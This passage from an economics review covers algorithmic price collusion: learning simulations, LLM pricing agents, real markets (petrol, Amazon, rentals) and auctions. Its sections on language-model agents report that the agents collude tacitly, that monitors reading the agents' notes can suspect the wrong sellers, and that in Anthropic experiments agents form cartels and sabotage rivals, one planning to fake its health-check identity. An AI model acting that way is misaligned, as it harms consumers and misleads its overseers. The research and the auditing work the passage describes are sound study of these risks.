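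It therefore helps to know whether a seller's software receives rivals' current prices before analysing the seller's own prices. Uncertainty about costs or demand seems to protect less against collusion than bad timing does. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion survived several forms of uncertainty, and Conjeaud and colleagues list Ballestero (2026), a study of randomly varying costs, among later work that supports this finding.

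### Pricing by language models

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because a firm buys them already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for the two firms in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each agent received up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of cooperating and no mention that the rival was a computer.

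The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. One version told the agents to avoid anything that would "undermine profitability". The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A shopkeeper could write either instruction without thinking about collusion. Asking the model would not have revealed this, since GPT-4 replied, when asked directly, that it would not help its user collude. The researchers report that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

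They then tested whether the agents' worries about price wars helped keep prices up. They reset each run to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost as much. Concern about price wars therefore affects these agents' prices, though a single sentence has only a modest effect.

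Monitoring such agents by reading their notes can mislead. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. Lee's larger experiment shows that reading the notes could also lead a monitor to suspect the wrong agents. He put the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers, and ran each of eleven line-ups 20 times. The DeepSeek agents used words like "collusion" most often, in 34% of their notes, but markets with only DeepSeek agents had an average index of 0.24. Markets with only Anthropic's Claude reached 0.79, and those with only Google's Gemini 0.72. Half of the DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price, yet the agents in them still described the result as tacit collusion.

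The index can also mislead. In 14 of the 20 runs with only OpenAI's GPT agents, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. The index averaged −0.15 across all 20 runs, which looks like fierce competition, so a monitor has to look at prices as well as profits.

Copies of one model may also charge the same high price because they share a default behavior. Every Gemini agent in Lee's experiment opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. In four of the all-Gemini markets the price settled at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers, and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned at competitive prices. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. When a rival newly undercut them after the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price only about one time in five.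 Their high prices therefore depended less on prompt punishment than the Q-learning programs' prices did, and more on a shared tendency to leave a settled price unchanged.

### Do differences between agents protect competition?

If agents coordinate partly because they are alike, a market with varied agents might be safer. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They instructed "patient" agents to value future profit and "short-sighted" agents to ignore it. The competitive price was again 1.47. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

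| The two sellers | Average price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one can see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when agents differ, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The 10% rise for the mixed pair is about halfway between the figures for two patient agents and two short-sighted ones, so the short-sighted agent may have lowered the price because it was short-sighted, not because it differed from its partner. They also did not test a pair in which both agents lacked their rival's past prices, so the fall to 7% may reflect missing information instead of unequal information. Differences in model size had almost no effect, because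 the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Keppo and colleagues' results for larger groups look more worrying when the benchmark matches the number of sellers. Three patient agents charged 2.00 on average, which is the monopoly price for three sellers under the logit formula. Four charged 1.63, which they report as 11% above the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers facing the same demand, which makes the rise about 23%.

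Lee's design suits the question better because it compares each mixed market with the average of the corresponding single-model markets. The index averaged 0.31 across all the mixtures and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mixing Gemini and Claude raised the index to 0.92. It fell to 0.02 in markets with one agent from each of the four companies, but that drop was no longer significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. The choice of models seems to matter more than the number of different models.

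In the mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to keep the price high, while Claude and DeepSeek agents charged a few cents less and earned more. An investigator who assumed that the most profitable seller had led the price rise would have identified the wrong seller.

### Anthropic's groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents pay the same wholesale price and each tries to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Their coordination was explicit rather than tacit, so anyone who read the messages would recognise it as a cartel.

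Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence of it, because competing sellers with identical costs might also charge the same price. Anthropic does not report how far these prices were above cost or what happened when an agent cut its price.

Other experiments in the same series show how easily similar behavior can be mistaken for coordination. In one, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents given no guidance on subject matter repeatedly titled a story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Similar behavior can also do damage without coordination. Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with automated requests, each trying to get its own work through. In one run they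 made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began to sabotage each other's work. One agent planned to make its version identify itself as a rival's in automatic health checks, so that the rival's software would leave it alone. Anyone relying on those checks would have had a false record of which program was running, which shows why telemetry that agents can alter is poor evidence of what they are doing. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

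### Mapping a frozen policy

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose an audit for an authority that can query firms' pricing programs but cannot see their code or training data. The auditor takes a copy of each program with learning switched off and records the price it would charge after every possible combination of recent prices. In a market with two firms and one period of memory, each pair of prices then leads to exactly one next pair. The auditor can map the whole strategy, with a point for each pair and an arrow to the pair that follows. From any point, the arrows eventually reach either a pair that leads back to itself or a repeating loop of several pairs.

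With three possible prices there are nine points. In one competitive strategy, all nine arrows lead straight to the point where both firms charge the low price. In one collusive strategy, the point where both firms charge the high price leads back to itself. Seven of the other eight points lead to the low-price point, which leads to the high-price point. Every route back to the high price therefore passes through the low-price point, and this bottleneck acts as the punishment.

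Three measurements capture the difference. The auditor counts the points whose routes pass through the busiest bottleneck: eight in the collusive example and one in the competitive example. She also counts the arrows that lead directly into the resting point and calculates the average number of steps needed to reach it. She can do all this without knowing the demand for the product, the competitive price or even which price each point represents.

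The three-price game has 101 known equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing only its own. Eschenbaum and Meylahn used these equilibria to find measurements that tracked the Collusion Index. They then tried the measurements on 1,800 pairs of policies learned by Q-learning in a game with fifteen prices, at discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95.

| Measurement | Correlation with the index, 101 equilibria | Correlation with the index, 1,800 learned pairs |
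|---|---|---|
| Size of the busiest bottleneck | +0.94 | +0.67 |
| Arrows into the resting point | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Average steps to the resting point | +0.87 | +0.57 |

The correlations for learned policies are high enough to be useful, but a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained. The bottleneck measurement worked best where collusion was common. Its correlation was 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.95 and almost zero at a discount factor of 0.1, where programs hardly colluded.

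The audit also misses strategies of permanent punishment, in which a single deviation makes both firms charge the low price for ever. The firms can't return to the high price after that, so it is cut off from the other points on the map. The audit measures only the largest connected part of the map, which looks exactly like competition. Of the 28 equilibria that the method classed as competitive, 27 used permanent punishment. Two firms following one of them could charge high prices indefinitely as long as neither deviated. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that Q-learning programs rarely learn such strategies, but a person could easily write one.

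The method is meant to screen for collusion, not to prove it. It has no established cut-off, and a bottleneck may reflect an operational limit or an arbitrary response to a situation that rarely came up in training. The authority would also have to verify that the firm uses the program it handed over. A complete map soon becomes impractical in larger markets. Four firms with fifteen possible prices each and two periods of memory have about 2.6 billion possible states.

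The method suits agents built on language models even less well. An agent can give different answers to the same question, and its answers also depend on its notes, so no single arrow leads from each point. An auditor could instead follow Fish and colleagues by resetting an agent to an earlier moment many times, changing only the rival's last price, and comparing the prices the agent then sets.

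## German petrol stations, Amazon sellers and rented homes: evidence from real markets

The German petrol market is a good place to study pricing software outside a simulation. Since 2013 every station has had to report its price changes to a public database almost immediately. The authorities required this because they were worried about tacit collusion and wanted drivers to find the cheapest petrol, but the database also lets a station's software track its rivals' prices.

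Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records for the first study of widespread pricing software in a real market. They found that the software raised margins (the gap between the pump price before tax and the wholesale price) only at stations with local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it.

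### Inferring who used the software

According to the trade press, pricing software that learns from data became widely available in Germany in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for the week when each station began to behave as though it had adopted the software.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) describe the method in a draft of the same paper. They followed about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018 and measured how often each one changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival's price change. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible turning point and kept the week when the station's behaviour before and after differed most clearly.

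A single break is weak evidence that a station adopted the software, since 13,133 stations had a statistically significant break in at least one measure. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if its clearest breaks in two or more measures fell within four weeks of each other. That left 3,323 stations, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017, just as the software reached the market.

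The timing of the changes is the best evidence that these stations had bought software, because the changes themselves were modest. Among stations with a break in the relevant measure, price changes rose from about six a day to nine, and the time taken to respond to a rival fell from 64 minutes to 54. A manager could achieve the same by checking competitors' prices more often. The researchers had based their measures on the advertised features of one product, from a2i Systems, which later told them that it had never been active in Germany.

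The published version no longer uses the size of price changes. It adds how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and the weather, and it classifies about 20% of stations as adopters, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a short article about the study.

### An instrument built from the brand

Stations that adopted pricing algorithms were already in denser areas and had more competitors than other stations, and they may have had better managers. A simple comparison of margins showed almost no effect of adoption, but any of these differences could have hidden one.

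Economists handle this problem with an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but does not otherwise affect a station's margin. Assad and colleagues used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a head office that favours the software will offer its stations training and perhaps money, whatever the conditions at any one station. When that share was ten percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 points more likely to have adopted. Using this instrument, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. In the published version, the figure is about 15%.

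The weak point is that a head office can change more than its software. If a brand told its managers in 2017 to watch rivals closely and stop undercutting them, many of its stations would show breaks, count as adopters and earn more, even without new software. The researchers got similar and somewhat larger results when they used local broadband quality, which no petrol brand controls, as the instrument. But they could not repeat this check on pairs of neighbouring stations, which gave the most important result, because their broadband data covered areas too large to tell neighbours apart.

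Misclassified stations can also bias the estimate. Assad and colleagues argue that missing some adopters would make it too small, because the undetected adopters would raise the average margin of the supposed non-adopters. That is right for a plain comparison, but an estimate that uses an instrument can be too large instead. Suppose the software raises margins by 1 cent, and a brand's support persuades half of its stations to adopt, so the brand's average margin rises by half a cent. If the researchers detect only half of those adopters, they will attribute the half-cent to a quarter of the stations and estimate the effect at 2 cents.

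### Stations with and without rivals

Software could raise margins by predicting costs and demand better, which would help a station with no competitors as much as any other. If it raised margins by weakening competition, only stations with competitors would benefit. The researchers therefore compared stations that were alone in their postcode with the rest, and then looked at postcodes with exactly two stations. Both stations eventually became adopters in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such postcodes. The estimates below are from the 2021 draft, in which the average margin was about 8.3 cents a litre.

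| | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters alone in their postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Adopters with rivals | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| One of two stations adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| Both stations adopted | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |
| Both, first six months | +0.6 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Both, seven to twelve months | +1.2 | about 0 to +2.4 |
| Both, after a year | +3.9 | +0.4 to +7.4 |

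The gap between lone stations and stations with rivals is less convincing than it sounds, because the range for lone stations includes the whole range for the others. The result for pairs is stronger. The rise of 3.2 cents is 38% of the usual margin, and Clark and Ershov's published figure is almost 40% for markets where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. The rise is also about the size that earlier studies found when petrol stations coordinated, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 66%.

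The delay before margins rose is the most suggestive part of the evidence. If the software were just better at forecasting, the gain should have come at once. If it were bad at competing, margins should have started high and fallen as it improved. A slow climb fits programs that learn by trial and error, as in the simulations. But human cartels can be slow too, and Assad and colleagues cite vitamin makers in the 1990s who took several years to raise their prices. A station owner who sees every price cut matched within minutes may also stop cutting. The estimate for the period more than a year after adoption depends on few markets, since most adopters switched in 2017 and the data end in 2018.

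Pricing behaviour in the same markets also changed once both stations had adopted. The chance that one responded to the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no such increase for price rises. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about 10% of days, and this practically stopped when both adopted. Speed of response was one of the measures used to define an adopter, which accounts for some of the faster matching but not for the difference between cuts and rises.

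Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, checked the German findings against Swedish data that showed which software each station used and when. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Simple rule-based software was widespread. In markets with two stations, algorithms seemed to respond to price cuts faster than people did, so the quick matching in Germany need not have come from software that learns. But too few Swedish stations used AI to show what happens when all the local rivals use it, which is the case that mattered in Germany.

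### Amazon's repricing rules

On Amazon, competing merchants sell the same product from one page, and most sales go to the offer that Amazon features, usually a cheap one. Many merchants pay for repricing software that follows a simple rule, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival until the price reaches a set minimum.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that merchants who started using pricing software cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%. The companies selling the software then developed "resetting" strategies to escape these price wars. In a talk abstract, Musolff describes these strategies as regularly raising a merchant's price, for example at night, to bait competitors into raising theirs. When a merchant with fewer than six serious competitors adopted a resetting strategy, competitors' prices and market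 prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

People designed this strategy, so we know a program didn't learn it. A competitor's program that always stays one cent below the cheapest rival will also raise its price when that rival does, even though its owner only wanted to undercut. One merchant's designer intended the higher market price, but the other merchants may have contributed to it without knowing.

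The American Antitrust Institute (2025) argues in an advocacy article that price cuts by real pricing algorithms are short-lived and followed by higher prices. Musolff's results show how that can happen, and his model suggests that if resetting spread, prices could rise significantly, to an average equal to the monopoly price. But the resulting cycles were still rare in his data, even though he studied products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool, so the price cuts may have lasted on most of Amazon.

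### Landlords who share software

In the American rental market, unlike the German petrol market, researchers know which software many of the sellers used. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, worked this out from old industry surveys, press releases and the social media profiles of management companies. They studied apartment buildings in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used software that recommended rents. Nearly all of it came from RealPage, which sold YieldStar and bought its main competitor, LRO, in December 2017.

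Calder-Wang and Kim distinguish two ways the software could change rents. It might help landlords respond faster to the market, or it might recommend the rents that maximise the combined profit of all its users. In a boom, both would mean higher rents and more empty flats, but in a slump, responding faster would mean lower rents and fewer empty flats. From 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged less than similar landlords without it and filled more of their flats. In the recovery they charged more and filled fewer. The software therefore did at least help landlords respond faster to the market, as its makers advertised.

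To look for coordination as well, the researchers estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They used these estimates to calculate each building's markup under two models, one in which each manager maximises only its own company's profit and one in which all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives the costs that each model implies. If a model is correct, the unexplained part of its implied costs should be unrelated to outside factors that affect markups but not costs.

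The joint-profit model did better for users of YieldStar and, separately, for users of LRO before the takeover. The researchers found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. This suggests that the pattern within each group was not simply due to a housing boom or a rise in building costs, which should affect both groups. They put the difference at an average of $25 a month per flat in 2019, with about 4.2 million flats affected. However, the test only compares two models, and the better one may still be wrong. After the takeover, the result was no longer statistically significant.

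Some economists read the same market differently. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose results Managerial Econ (2026) summarises, argue that sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder. They also point out that a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so neighbouring landlords are not close competitors and gain little by colluding. Writing for PYMNTS, they use this to explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's figure is so small. Their argument concerns the size of the effect and does not rule out some coordination. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), addresses the underlying difficulty that pooling information can change rents even when nobody colludes.

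The courts have not resolved the matter. Private lawsuits against RealPage and its customers began in 2022. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and settled in November 2025, while cases by state attorneys general and against other vendors continued. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) reports that the court in the private litigation refused to treat the alleged scheme as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not fully handed over their pricing to the software.

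### Fast rules can raise prices without collusion

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) offers an explanation that requires neither learning nor a shared vendor. In hourly data from five large online retailers, some firms updated prices more often than others, and the faster ones seemed to use automatic rules based on rivals' prices. A slow retailer has less to gain from cutting prices if it expects a fast rival to react to every price it posts.

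The two-seller market from the simulations shows roughly how large this effect is. The competitive price was 1.473 when both firms chose at the same time. Suppose instead that a slow firm posts its price first and a fast firm always replies with its most profitable price. The slow firm then does best by charging about 1.64, and the fast firm replies with about 1.55. Both earn more than under ordinary competition, and the fast firm gains more. The Collusion Index is about 0.38, although neither firm has learned anything or punished the other. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, treats such prices as a distinct kind of harm to consumers because they are above the competitive level without any collusion.

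Assad and colleagues tested this explanation with data from German petrol stations. If a difference in speed raises prices, margins should rise when only one of two stations adopts pricing software, but they found no such rise. They concluded that the model does not fit petrol stations, but their data are weak evidence against it. The estimate for a single adopter is consistent with a rise of up to about a tenth of the usual margin. And if adoption shortens a station's response time only from 64 minutes to 54, the difference in speed is small.

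### Did competitors agree to adopt?

Shared software is a common cause that somebody designed. A firm that writes its own pricing program wants to profit from using it, but a vendor wants to profit from selling it, and knows that its customers will use the program to compete with each other. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, worked out how a vendor would design the program both if competitors had agreed to adopt it together and if each had decided alone.

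With an agreement, the vendor in effect manages a cartel, and can push prices higher as more firms join. Without one, a firm will pay only for what it gains by adopting the software instead of staying out. Softening competition would therefore give no firm a reason to buy the software, because firms that stayed out would also benefit from their rivals' higher prices, without paying for it.

This leads to a test of whether firms coordinated their adoption. If they did, adopters charge more on average than non-adopters, and adopters' average price rises with the share of firms that adopt. If they adopted independently, both groups charge the same on average, and adopters' average price does not depend on that share. For example, if landlords with the software charge an average of $1,500 where a fifth of buildings use it and $1,540 where four fifths do, that suggests an agreement, provided the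 neighbourhoods are otherwise alike.

The proviso is the difficult part. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords charged more and had more empty flats where more of their neighbours used the same software, but they warn that rising costs across a neighbourhood could produce the same pattern. Harrington's model also assumes that all firms have the same costs and face similar demand, which is not true of apartment buildings. Even a clear positive result would point to an agreement between people, which would count against the idea that nobody designed the coordination.

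### Higher prices from an unknown mechanism

The evidence that pricing software raised some prices is fairly good. It is strongest for Amazon, where Musolff could see merchants begin to use particular strategies. It is weakest for Germany, where the researchers used the same price records to infer which stations had adopted the software and to construct their main instrumental variable. None of this evidence shows that programs learned to coordinate on their own. Harrington wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet documented such learning in a real market.

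More price data would not be enough to show why prices are high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that two pricing strategies can lead to near-monopoly prices even when neither threatens to punish undercutting. High prices could therefore result from strategies that punish undercutting, from strategies that don't, or from a vendor that recommends high prices. Calder-Wang and Kim say they cannot explain how the coordination they measured arises because they have no access to the algorithms, and they suggest that authorities could demand access. Even with almost every petrol price in Germany, researchers do not know whether two neighbouring stations use the same pricing program. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities start with a census of pricing software at petrol stations.

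## Advertising auctions: automated bidders that settle on low bids

In an advertising auction the buyers use the software, so coordination would show up as low bids instead of high prices, and the company that sells the space would lose revenue. Unlike a driver or a tenant, that company has detailed records of the bidding. Outsiders see hardly any of these records, so most of what researchers know comes from simulations.

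When a single space is for sale, the highest bidder's advertisement appears. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If the top two bids are $1.00 and $0.60, the winner pays $1.00 in a first-price auction and $0.60 in a second-price auction.

In a second-price auction, an advertiser can bid what the space is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, it has to bid less than that to make a profit, and how much less depends on what its rivals bid. Nobody can work this out by hand for thousands of auctions a day, so advertisers leave it to bidding software. The platform often supplies this software, as Google does with Smart Bidding.

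### Low bids without punishment

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders competing for an item worth 1 to each. The bidders used Q-learning and chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. They kept one score for each bid, had no memory of earlier auctions, and learned only whether they had won. In both first-price and second-price auctions, competition should push both bids up to 0.95.

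The researchers did 1,000 runs of a million auctions each under each rule. In second-price auctions, the bidders always ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, they settled on much lower bids, and the seller received 0.24 on average.

The most obvious objection to the similar experiments with pricing programs was that the programs learned slowly. This matters less in advertising because auctions are so frequent. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the New York Times website alone sold more than 25 million advertisements a day in late 2021. At that rate a million auctions take about an hour, though any one advertiser wants only some of the space.

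Bids stay low because each program updates only the score of the bid it has just made. Suppose both programs are bidding 0.30. Each wins half the time at a profit of 0.70, earning an average of 0.35 per auction. Then one tries 0.35 by chance, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing, so it tries different bids and may also settle on 0.35. Each then earns 0.325, slightly less than before, but the first program's score for 0.30 still dates from when both were bidding it. Both programs drift away from 0.35, and if they happen to try lower bids at about the same time, they can settle there again.

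In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival's 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to keep its winning bid low. The rival then has to bid higher to start winning again, and bids rise to the top of the range and stay there.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this account against others. Bidding stayed competitive when the winner paid a blend of the two bids, made up mostly of the second-highest. Bidding one's full value is not always safe under that rule, which suggests that its safety in second-price auctions is not the only reason bidding there is competitive. Second-price bidders that started at 0.40 did not stay there. Giving the programs an artificial push towards lower bids, however, produced low bids in second-price auctions too.

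Like the sellers without memory that Conjeaud and colleagues described, these programs cannot punish each other, so their low bids are not collusion under the stricter definition, even though the seller loses three quarters of its revenue. The programs were also not especially good at choosing bids. When the researchers added a third bidder that bid at random, the other two would have done best at 0.50, but they mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65.

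A small rule change, telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won, restored competition in the simulations and raised bids to about 0.90. Google began sharing this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price. A program can use it to work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its scores at once, so the score for 0.30 drops sharply as soon as a rival moves to 0.35. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same information could weaken competition if programs remembered their rivals' bids, because they could then learn to take turns winning.

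### Different software reverses the result

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) found the opposite pattern with a different learning rule, multiplicative weights, which makes a bid more likely the better it would have done in past auctions. In the paper's second-price simulation, the item was worth 1 to one bidder and 0.50 to the other. The stronger bidder always won, as it should, but paid only 0.27 on average instead of 0.50. The price was set by the weaker bidder's bids, and because that bidder lost no matter how much it bid, nothing pushed its bids up to 0.50. In first-price auctions, the stronger bidder paid about 0.50.

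The two results are probably compatible. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders valued the item equally, so a loser could always gain by bidding more. In first-price auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan's programs behaved like Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders that were told the winning bid, because both kinds learn how bids they did not make would have done.

Advertisers can make the problem worse by giving their own software false values. An advertiser who values an item at 0.40 would always lose to one who values it at 0.50, but if it tells its program that the item is worth 1, it will always win and pay 0.27 on average. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated a first-price auction for two advertising positions. When both advertisers gave their programs honest instructions, the seller received 31% of the total value, close to the 33% that standard theory predicts. When both chose their instructions strategically,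 the seller's share fell to 11%.

Many advertisers also have a fixed budget, and "pacing" software lowers their bids so that the money lasts. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023; revised March 2026) compares pacing with two kinds of learning software. With Q-learning and fixed values, the auction format made almost no difference on average once other settings varied, so Banchio and Skrzypacz's large gap may depend on their set-up. First-price auctions raised less money than second-price ones when the learning programs also used information about each auction, but more when bidders used pacing software.

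Pacing matters most for monitoring because the large advertising platforms mainly use it. Rawat warns that it can hold down bids and produce results that look like collusion. The seller can lose the same amount whether a program explores too little, is saving its budget, or has learned to punish rivals. Low bids are therefore weak evidence of coordination unless the analyst also knows the budgets. Increasing one advertiser's budget would help distinguish these explanations, since a program that was only saving money should then bid more.

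### Agencies that bid for competitors

Many advertisers hand their bidding to a marketing agency, which may also work for their competitors. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) analyses what happens when an agency maximises its clients' combined profit in a generalised second-price auction. Search engines such as Google and Bing use this type of auction to sell several positions on one page. The highest bidder gets the top position and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next position and pays the third-highest bid, and so on.

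In one example, five advertisers compete for four positions. They value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, respectively, and the last gets no position. The agency represents the first and the third.

| Position | Clicks | Price per click, all bidding separately | Price per click, with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $3.15 | $2.90 |
| 2 | 10 | $2.30 | $1.80 |
| 3 | 5 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| 4 | 2 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
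| Search engine's revenue | | $96 | $86 |

The agency cuts the third advertiser's bid from $2.30 to $1.80. This saves $5 for the second advertiser, which is not a client. The second position is now cheaper, so the second advertiser has less reason to compete for the top one and lowers its own bid from $3.15 to $2.90. That saves the agency's first client $5. Half of the search engine's loss therefore comes from an independent advertiser's ordinary response to the agency.

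An outsider could not detect this from a single auction, because the third advertiser would also have bid $1.80 on its own if a click had been worth $2 to it instead of $3.

*Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by comparing many auctions for the same search term. A large search engine gave the researchers its internal records for 71 popular terms on 12 days in late 2010 and early 2011. For each term, one agency represented exactly two of the advertisers. Coordinated bidding fitted the data better than competition for 55% of the terms. The researchers estimated that the search engine lost at most 5.3% to 10.4% of revenue, and that about three quarters of the loss came from independent advertisers lowering their bids in response.

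To someone who saw only the advertisers' names, these would look like rivals coordinating their bids. The search engine's records also listed the advertisers' shared agency, which explained the coordination. The researchers consider the practice generally lawful, because an agency may arrange its clients' bids as it likes unless the advertisers hired it to collude.

Newer evidence comes from electricity markets, where owners of large batteries let shared software bid for them. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines the two dominant products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, and rejects the hypothesis that the software bid only in each owner's separate interest. As with the landlords who used RealPage, the coordination may come from the vendor.

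### Regret

A bidder's regret is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing one of its bids with another, if its rivals' bids had stayed the same. Suppose an advertiser values each ad space at $1 and enters 100 first-price auctions, where bids are multiples of five cents and ties are split evenly. In 50 quiet auctions, it and its rival both bid $0.30, and each wins 25. In 50 busy auctions, the rival bids $0.65, and the advertiser wins them all by bidding $0.70.

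| Bid it made | Actual profit | If it had bid $0.30 | If it had bid $0.35 | If it had bid $0.70 | Most it could have gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 (50 times) | $17.50 | $17.50 | $32.50 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $0.70 (50 times) | $15.00 | $0 | $0 | $15.00 | $0 |
| All 100 auctions | $32.50 | $17.50 | $32.50 | $30.00 | |

Replacing every $0.30 bid with $0.35 would have earned $15 more over the 100 auctions, so the regret is $0.15 per auction. Economists call this calibrated regret. A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the actual profit with the profit from using the best single bid in all 100 auctions. The best single bid is $0.35, which would have earned the same profit as the advertiser's actual bids, so best-in-hindsight regret is zero and does not detect the restraint in the quiet auctions.

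Regret can reveal collusion because it is calculated without accounting for retaliation. A colluding bidder passes up an immediate gain to avoid retaliation from its rival, and that gain counts as regret.

### Auditing a seller from its own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, turned this idea into an audit. They designed it for sellers who set prices, but the same logic applies to bidders, with the item's value replacing the seller's cost. A seller counts as plausibly non-collusive if its calibrated regret shrinks towards zero for at least one plausible cost. The auditor doesn't need the program's code or any records from rivals. The audit also allows sellers to raise prices together when demand rises, as hotels do on busy days, because responding to demand is not collusion.

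For each round, the seller has to record the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability that its program would choose each possible price. The auditor needs these probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. If the program charges a price 1% of the time, the auditor counts each sale at that price 100 times to make up for the rounds in which the program charged something else. This works only if the program charges every possible price some of the time.

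Hartline and colleagues also derived how many rounds of data are enough:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × p / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, p is the highest of them, r is the regret the auditor will tolerate, π is the smallest probability with which the program uses any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerated regret of 0.05, a smallest probability of 1% and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. That would take nearly 13,000 years for a shop that set a new price every minute, but about nine months at the rate of advertising on the New York Times website. The formula is cautious, and less data may be enough in practice, but the method suits advertising better than petrol.

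The random prices also have a drawback, because with ten prices at 1% each, the program has to choose at random a tenth of the time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped the requirement to try every price. If a seller never charges a certain price, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did use. The seller passes only if its regret is low even on that unfavourable assumption.

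Hartline and colleagues also point out that two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while keeping prices above the competitive level, which follows from a 1997 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. One of the two sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* would therefore fail the audit, even though neither threatens the other. An innocent seller can also fail if its program is bad at maximising profit. The researchers think this is acceptable because good programs are easy to obtain.

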